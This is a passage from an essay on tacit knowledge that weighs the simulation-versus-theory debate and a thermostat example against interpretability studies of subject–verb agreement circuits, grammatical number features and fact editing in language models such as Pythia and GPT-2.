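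On this view, the thermostat draws on one piece of information, that it should heat below 19 °C. The calculator draws on a few facts about digits, and an English speaker on a great many facts about words and sentences. This fits Level 1.5 quite well, since "one fact about when to heat" is a possible answer to Peacocke's question. It also removes the need for a sharp line between devices that draw on information and devices that don't. However, the statement "this network draws on information" is then almost worthless unless it specifies which information.

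### A heart that counts as a theory of hearts

A generous account has another problem, which emerged in a dispute about how people understand each other. According to "theory theory", we predict what someone will do by using a tacit theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, as we may use a tacit grammar when we talk. Simulationists say that we instead use our own minds as models. On their view, we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation, let our own decision-making run without acting on the result, and expect the other person to do what we would have done.

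Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, noticed that on his own account of tacit knowledge, predicting people by simulation might be the same as predicting them with a theory. When I simulate other people, each part of my own decision-making helps to produce many of my predictions about them. If this causal structure matches the structure of a theory about decisions, then I have tacit knowledge of that theory, even though simulation was supposed to work without one.

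Heal's *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) extends the argument to hearts. Suppose I could unhook my heart for a moment and feed it false signals without noticing. Someone tells me that a friend has climbed three flights of stairs, my heart responds as if I had climbed them, and I think "120 beats a minute". The size of my heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole class of my answers, so if an illness changed one of them, all the answers in that class would change together. By Davies's account, my heart gives me a tacit theory of hearts. Heal then imagines somebody who uses a spare mind to predict other people, and who would likewise count as having a theory of minds encoded in it.

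Stich and Shaun Nichols tried to keep the two positions apart by proposing that a tacit theory must be stored outside the mechanism we use for our own decisions. The spare mind would then be a theory but one's own mind would not, and Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on this difference. Heal finds it more promising to require that a theory consist of something like sentences, but notes that the brain may contain nothing that clearly fits either description.

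Davies's answer appeals to what the states are about. If I predict your action by imagining "I believe that *p*", the transitions in my mind run between thoughts about beliefs, and the mechanism behind them may embody a psychological theory. If I imagine only that *p*, they run between thoughts about the world. Davies and Stone developed this answer in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, and Robins illustrates it with their example. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B", and wants to know what else she believes. He considers the two statements himself, concludes that A is true, and expects Yvonne to believe A. His inference to A uses a principle of logic, not one about how people think.

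Robins objects that this works only if Vincent can ignore which of Yvonne's states are beliefs and which are desires. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and believes she will go if it is sunny. Vincent will predict one thing if she believes it is sunny and another if she only wishes it were, so his simulation has to track this psychological difference. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) makes a similar distinction, finding little risk of collapse when we simulate how people reason about what is true, but a very great risk when we simulate how they decide what to do, if such decisions need a desire as well as a belief. Heal prefers to leave inner mechanisms out of the dispute and argues that our ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of our ability to think about the things they think about.

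The same trouble arises for the thermostat. The movement of its strip follows the equation

movement in millimetres = 0.1 × (25 − T),

and this equation, written as a causal model, is an exact abstraction of the strip. On a generous enough account, the thermostat then has tacit knowledge of how metals shrink in the cold. By the same reasoning, every neural network has tacit knowledge of the arithmetic that its units perform, and every brain has tacit knowledge of neuroscience. The restriction to states with content doesn't help with the heart, because the question about the friend on the stairs and the answer "120 beats a minute" are both about the friend's heart. The restriction would have to apply to the steps in between as well.

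Heal, crediting Peacocke, mentions an oddity that offers a better way to separate the cases. A theory that consists of a specimen of the thing it is about seems bound to be true. The thermostat's setting can be wrong, because its maker may have fixed the switch so that the heating comes on at 17 °C when the dial is set to 19. But the strip can't be wrong about how strips bend, because it is itself a strip. Heal does not think this rules out speaking of a tacit theory, and she even calls the knowledge superior to the ordinary kind. For Level 1.5, though, it gives us a reason to say that the equation describes the strip, while the setting is information the thermostat draws on. A rule of agreement is like the setting, because a network could have the rule "agree with the nearest noun", which would be a mistake about English, but no network can be mistaken about the sums its own units carry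 out.

### The devices compared

The conditions fall into two easily confused groups. The first (content at both ends, stored context, and a function from learning or selection) bears on whether a device has states that are about anything. The second (a common cause and success on new cases) bears on whether it has a general rule. The thermostat does badly on the first group but well on the second, and a look-up reader that learned its entries does the opposite. So there is a better case that the thermostat has its one rule than that List has any of Syst's 15.

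In the table, the trained network is a language model with a state for the subject's number that has passed the swap test. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his constraints on tacit knowledge. Budding argues that the architecture of language models allows them to, but we have to test whether a given model has a common cause for agreement. "Open" means that the answer depends on facts about the bird, the fielder or the particular network.

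| Condition | Thermostat | Calculator | Kingfisher | Fielder | Look-up reader (List) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps come out as the rule predicts | yes | yes | open | open | yes, if it adds up its units | yes |
| One common cause for all cases of the rule | yes | yes | open | open | no | open |
| Inputs and outputs have content | disputed | yes | open | open | yes | yes |
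| Several rules combine | no | yes | no | no | no | open |
| Responses depend on stored context | no | yes | open | yes, over moments | no | yes |
| Function comes from learning or selection | no | no | yes | yes | only if trained | yes |
| Succeeds on new cases because of the rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | open |
| Integrated with beliefs | no | no | no | no | no | no |

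## Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied several language models closely enough to provide some evidence on whether trained networks have a common cause for subject-verb agreement, and whether it works on new sentences. Their results support claims of different strengths: that a model conforms to the agreement rule, that it uses an internal state carrying the subject's number, that this state is a common cause for many kinds of sentence, or that one change to the mechanism changes the verb in every case the rule covers.

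Most of the work concerns how models use their inner states. In 2018 and 2019, two groups traced grammatical agreement to components inside LSTMs, the recurrent networks that language models relied on before transformers. In 2024, Arora and colleagues published CausalGym, a set of syntactic test sentences. They used it to compare methods for finding the states that control a model's choices. Distributed alignment search did best, and researchers have used it regularly on syntax since.

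### An agreement circuit in Pythia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the mechanism behind subject–verb agreement in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. They used pairs of sentence openings such as *The guard near the doctors* and *The guards near the doctors*, which differ only in the number of the subject. In 94.8 per cent of 192 pairs, the model preferred the singular verb after the first opening and the plural verb after the second. All the errors were on sentences with an attractor.

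That result shows only conformity. To look for causes, Yao and colleagues measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb, using the average of

G = log(probability of the right verb ÷ probability of the wrong verb).

For these sentences G is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. If we change the subject's number but go on scoring the original verb as right, G becomes −3.48. The researchers then carried out interchange interventions on some of the model's components, with the other sentence of the pair as the source. The effect of this swap, as a share of the effect of changing the subject itself, is

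(3.48 − G after the swap) ÷ (3.48 + 3.48).

They found a small set of components for which this share is large. It consists of 18 neurons, which are single units inside the multilayer perceptrons, and one attention head, a subdivision of a layer's attention part. The components work in three steps:

1. At the subject, ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or to words that are not nouns.
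2. The attention head carries this signal from the subject to the last word before the verb.
3. At that last word, eight neurons in the two final layers adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Three of them favour the right verb and five work against it.

When the researchers swapped all these components together, G fell from 3.48 to −2.30, 83 per cent of the full effect, and the wrong verb became about ten times as probable as the right one. When they instead set the components to their average values, G fell to 0.76, and the right verb was only about twice as probable as the wrong one. As a control, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with those from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. G hardly changed (3.54). The 18 neurons are about one in 6,000 of the neurons in those layers and positions.

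They also applied distributed alignment search to the head's output, a list of 256 numbers, and found that a single direction in that space accounted for the head's whole effect. Swapping along that direction produced 71 per cent of the full change in the verb, compared with 68 per cent for swapping the entire output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions did nothing useful. So the model has a state that plays the role of the variable S in the agreement model, and its choice of verb depends on that state.

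The researchers chose the components using sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as *near the doctors*, and then tried the swap on other material:

| Sentences | Example | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | *The guard near the doctors* | 83% |
| Relative clause, guard as its subject | *The guard that liked the doctor* | 89% |
| Relative clause, guard as its object | *The guard that the doctor liked* | 80% |
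| Nothing in between | *The guard* | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | *The walls of the nave* | 82% |
| 13 other subject nouns | *The lawyer near the doctors* | 82% |
| 36 other verbs | *The guard near the doctors* runs/run | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | *The guard near the doctors often* | 42% |

Swaps also worked between different kinds of sentence. Values from sentences with a relative clause, such as *that liked the doctor*, changed the verb after *The guard near the doctors* even more than values from other sentences with a prepositional phrase did.

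This is good evidence of a common cause. Although List also passed the swap test, each of its middle units was active for only one string, and the shared part we swapped existed only as a pattern across 25 separate entries. But the Pythia neurons are active for plural subjects in general. When the subject is plural, one of the eight neurons before the verb, for instance, raises the probabilities of *are*, *were* and *have* and lowers those of *is*, *was* and *has*. This is more like B's connection in Syst than like an entry in List.

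The adverb is the exception. After *The guard near the doctors often*, the model still favors the right verb as strongly as before (G is 3.70). But the swap lowers G only to 0.56, so the model still favors the original verb and must be getting much of the subject's number by some other route. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons before the verb may be specific to verbs that come directly after a noun phrase. If so, Pythia resembles the reader that had separate units for BA and BE but general rules for last letters, since one part of its mechanism would apply to all cases and another only to some. Either way, the 18 neurons are not the complete mechanism. A second attention head carries some of the same signal, and the first layer seems to do the initial detection of plural nouns. The researchers picked some candidates by hand and don't claim that their circuit is the smallest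 or the best.

They also followed the model through training. By step 2,000 of 143,000 it already got 99 per cent of the pairs right. At that point, about 555 neurons at the subject were needed to produce half of the full effect, and two heads in the last layer carried the signal. By the end, 31 neurons were enough, and a head in an earlier layer carried the signal instead. Nobody who looked only at the model's verbs would have noticed this change. The model may have had something like a list at first and a rule later, or it may have drawn on the same information throughout and come to store it more compactly. To decide, we would need to know how many cases each of the 555 early neurons served.

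### Plural subjects and the singular default

A swap gives the subject a complete singular or plural state from another sentence. Other interventions can remove something without replacing it, and these provide more evidence about which information the model uses.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the 70-million-weight version of Pythia. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, as in *the men in the park*, the model continued with a singular verb. When they added plural features to a singular subject, it continued with a plural verb. Singular features had much less influence. The pattern was similar in two larger models,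 Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

Consider two ways to state the information behind agreement:

- A singular subject takes a singular verb, and a plural subject takes a plural verb.
- A plural subject takes a plural verb, and any other subject takes a singular verb.

Removing the plural features distinguishes the two statements, which the swap test cannot do because both predict the same verb after every swap. If the first statement is true, the model should favor neither verb form when the subject has no mark for either number, whereas the second predicts a singular verb, which the model produced. The ten neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject also fit the second statement, because they respond about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that are not nouns. Early in training, before learning agreement, their models chose singular verbs after every subject, which fits the second statement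 too.

But the second statement doesn't describe the whole mechanism. In the larger Pythia model, two of the three neurons that favour the right verb are active when the subject is singular, so by the time the model reaches the verb, it has signals for both singular and plural. The model must have converted something like the absence of a plural mark into a positive signal earlier.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that some of the features active on plural nouns in the small Pythia model have no effect on the verb. These features carry information about number that the model does not draw on when it chooses a verb.

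### One mechanism for several constructions

A grammar usually treats constructions that look different as cases of one principle. *I know who the man liked* has a gap after *liked*, like the one after *lose* in *Which key did you lose?*, so it can end there. *I know that the man liked* has no gap, so *liked* still needs an object, such as *him*. Linguists propose the same kind of gap in relative clauses (*the boy who the man liked*) and in sentences like *It was the boy that the man liked*.

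Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models also treat filler-gap constructions as one phenomenon. They used distributed alignment search on seven constructions to find a single direction that controls whether the model expects a gap. They learned the direction from some constructions and tested it on one they had left out. In single-clause sentences, its effect on the left-out construction was significantly larger at every position than its effect on either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other was a set of sentences where the model also had to choose between a full stop and *him*, but the choice depended only on whether the verb was one like *ran* or one like *liked*. The effect was larger than on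 this second control, so the direction does more than switch the model between a full stop and *him*.

The transfer was uneven. Some questions and relative clauses benefited less than the other constructions, and the effect was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things. The mechanism also did not seem to carry over between sentences with one clause boundary and sentences with two. We would expect a single rule for displaced phrases to apply equally in all these cases. The evidence suggests that the constructions have a partly shared cause, with less in common than linguists' theories posit but more than if each had a separate mechanism. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of experiment to other languages, and *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) extends it to "islands", the phrases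 out of which a question word cannot easily move.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether language models use the same units for different kinds of agreement. English has agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun (*this key*, *these keys*) and between a pronoun and what it refers to. For each of 67 syntactic phenomena, the researchers found the one per cent of units in each of seven models whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. On average, different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of these units, while agreement shared only 6 to 8 per cent with other phenomena. Switching off the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units.

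This is weaker evidence for a common cause than it may seem. The researchers switched off the units for each phenomenon to test whether they matter to it, but they did not test the shared units on their own, and they describe their analyses as mainly correlational. The effect of switching units off ranged from less than one point in one model to 21 points in another. When the researchers changed nouns or verbs to alter only a sentence's meaning, 13 per cent of the units that responded were also agreement units, not far below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

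*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examines a distinction between verb classes from Minimalism, Chomsky's later theory of syntax. The distinction has little to do with the words on the surface. The experimenters replaced the state of a sentence's main verb with that of a verb from another class, then measured how far apart a probe placed certain words of the subordinate clause. In 8 of 13 models, all four measurements moved in the direction the theory predicts. Exchanging two verbs of the same class had far smaller effects, with no consistent direction. The main verb's state therefore affects how these models encode the rest of the sentence. This does not yet show that the models use the distinction, because the experiment measured the probe's output and not the models' prediction of the next word.

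### Reversing agreement throughout a text

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman 2026) came closer to altering agreement as a whole. Schiffman looked for directions that are both highly active in a model and influential on its choice between singular and plural verbs. In each of six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one direction in a late layer stood out from the rest. Keeping only this direction preserved agreement, and removing it destroyed agreement.

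Schiffman then reversed the value along the direction, so that a value on the plural side became an equally large value on the singular side. In one case, after *The key next to the cabinets*, the probability of *is* fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of *are* rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the reversal at every step as the models wrote freely, GPT-2 wrote *all men is created equal* and Llama 3.1 wrote *we has*. Schiffman had defined the direction using only *is*, *are*, *was* and *were*, but the errors spread to other verbs.

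This could be described as replacing the rule "verbs agree with their subjects" with "verbs disagree with their subjects" or, as Schiffman describes it, as switching a variable for grammatical number. Both descriptions predict the same text. The experiment doesn't establish that the models have a general rule, because List would pass the equivalent test. We could insert a fixed operation between List's middle and output layers that exchanges the B part and the D part of every activation. If the output layer adds up its units, List will then begin all 25 B-strings with /d/ and all 25 D-strings with /b/, although it still has 125 separate entries. The spread to other verbs is better evidence because it shows that many verbs depend on one direction, but it doesn't show whether a single component connects that direction to all of them.

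### Davies's constraints and edited facts

The most direct way to alter a rule is to change the weights. Researchers have mostly done this with facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, and Budding relies on their results to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge. The argument starts from three constraints that Davies set out in 1990:

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs have content.
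- Causal systematicity: transitions that share a pattern of meaning have a common cause.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that are alike in meaning share some property that makes the same mechanism respond to them. (Here "syntactic" refers to the physical form of a state, not to grammar.)

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the third constraint. Such a network represents *coffee* by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern differs between *drinking coffee* and *a cup of coffee*. If the patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that they set off the same mechanism, so the second constraint fails too.

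Budding replies with a weaker version of the third constraint. Language models turn words into vectors so that words with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Budding thinks the two patterns for *coffee* need not share an exact property, as long as they are close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

Nearness between vectors may be enough for facts about coffee, but it is the wrong relation for subject-verb agreement. *Key* and *keys* should have nearby vectors because they mean almost the same thing, yet they need different verb forms. *Keys* needs the same form as *senators*, though the two words have little in common except being plural. The agreement studies suggest a better reply to Davies. The vectors for *keys* and *senators* can be far apart and still have the same component along one direction, and later parts of the model can respond to that component alone. The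 ten neurons at the subject in Pythia work roughly this way. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and found that, on average, they were strongly active only for the plurals. Because a shared component is a shared property, the original constraint may not need weakening in this case.

For causal systematicity, Budding's evidence is a 2022 study of fact editing by Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treated such a module as a memory that pairs keys with values, where the key is a pattern representing, for example, the Eiffel Tower, and the value holds what the model has stored about it. Their method, ROME, changes the weights so that the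 same key retrieves a new value. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model's answer to a question about walking to the tower also included the Brandenburg Gate. Edits generally carried over to paraphrases and left most other facts unchanged. Budding concludes that the module acts as a common cause for all the ways of asking about one fact, but notes that edits sometimes fail to spread or spread too far. Budding also notes that Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places work about as well, so the tracing step may not locate the cause.

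Later tests were less favourable. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed *The capital of Canada is* with *Rome*, but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with *Ottawa*. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. In their larger test, edits succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on the original wording, but much less often on reversed statements and synonyms. They also cite an evaluation in which edits carried over to simple rephrasings about 90 per cent of the time, but to consequences only about 50 per cent. For instance, if a model is edited so that someone studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College, it should also change the city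 where that person was a student from Dublin to Boston.

Even a perfect edit of this kind would tell us little about grammar. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can be worded in many ways but concerns only one tower, so its common cause resembles an entry in List that several spellings can retrieve. A rule of agreement has to cover unrelated subjects. Niu and colleagues used the same method to edit a model's agreement, so that *The authors near the taxi drivers* would continue with *is*. The change carried over to another sentence about *the authors*, but *the pilots* still took *are*. This doesn't show that the model lacks a general rule, because ROME attaches each change to the representation of a particular subject. It was likely to produce an exception for *authors*, just as we might teach someone that *police* takes a plural verb without changing anything else they know.

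Another method sets selected neurons to zero instead of changing weights. Niu and colleagues used it on BERT, where they found one neuron associated with *this* and *that* and another associated with *these* and *those*. Switching off the second also made other plural words, such as *several* and *both*, less probable. But it lowered the probability of *scattered* too, which tends to occur with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one. The interventions overturned at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between determiners. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns in how words occur together, not knowledge of facts or grammar. That may be right for the neurons they found, but it doesn't extend to the Pythia circuit, where the intervention usually reversed the verb.

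Recent experiments confirm that facts and rules take different forms in a language model's weights, at least when someone writes them there deliberately. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), strong AI models edited the weights of a small Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to give it new abilities. For the past tense, the editor added one direction for the regular pattern and stored the irregular verbs separately. The small model then got 87 per cent of the test items right, none of which any editor had seen. For capitals, antonyms and translations, the editor had to store the answers one by one, and the small model scored between 0 and 17 per cent on unseen items. So a network of this type can hold a grammatical rule as a unit and store its exceptions separately. The edits do not show whether ordinary training produces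 the same arrangement.

### Which grammar a model draws on

Suppose that Pythia's circuit is a common cause for agreement after noun phrases. Balcarras argues that anyone who meets the conditions for knowing one grammar also meets them for others, and this argument still applies to the circuit. Two of our small grammars differ only in whether *to the cabinet* attaches to *the keys* or to *keys*. The circuit carries the number of *keys* from the noun to the last word before the verb, and nothing in it records how the words in between group together, so it fits both grammars equally well. It also fits the bent grammar, since none of the test sentences comes near 100,000 words.

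The circuit is relevant to the choice between the four-rule and eight-rule grammars. In Pythia, one direction in one attention head encodes both singular and plural, as we would expect if the model used the four-rule grammar's single agreement rule. At the last word before the verb, however, different neurons respond to singular and plural subjects, which looks more like the separate rules of the eight-rule grammar. Neither grammar describes both stages, so a Level 1.5 description of this model might have to cite different information at each.

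These findings support Level 1.5 claims about single pieces of information better than claims about whole grammars. It is reasonable to say that Pythia draws on the information that the subject is plural when it predicts a verb directly after a noun phrase. There is some evidence that it also draws on the general fact that plural subjects take plural verbs, since the same neurons serve many subjects and, on average, many verbs. No one has shown that it draws on a particular grammar of English, in which this fact would be one rule among many.

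Support for the general fact also depends on what counts as a new case. The 13 other nouns in the table, including *lawyer*, *nurse* and *painter*, were not used in the search for the circuit, but the model had seen them in training. An agreement test like the one that changed the currency in price questions would use invented nouns, such as *wugs*, and check whether the circuit's activity predicts when the model gets the verb right.
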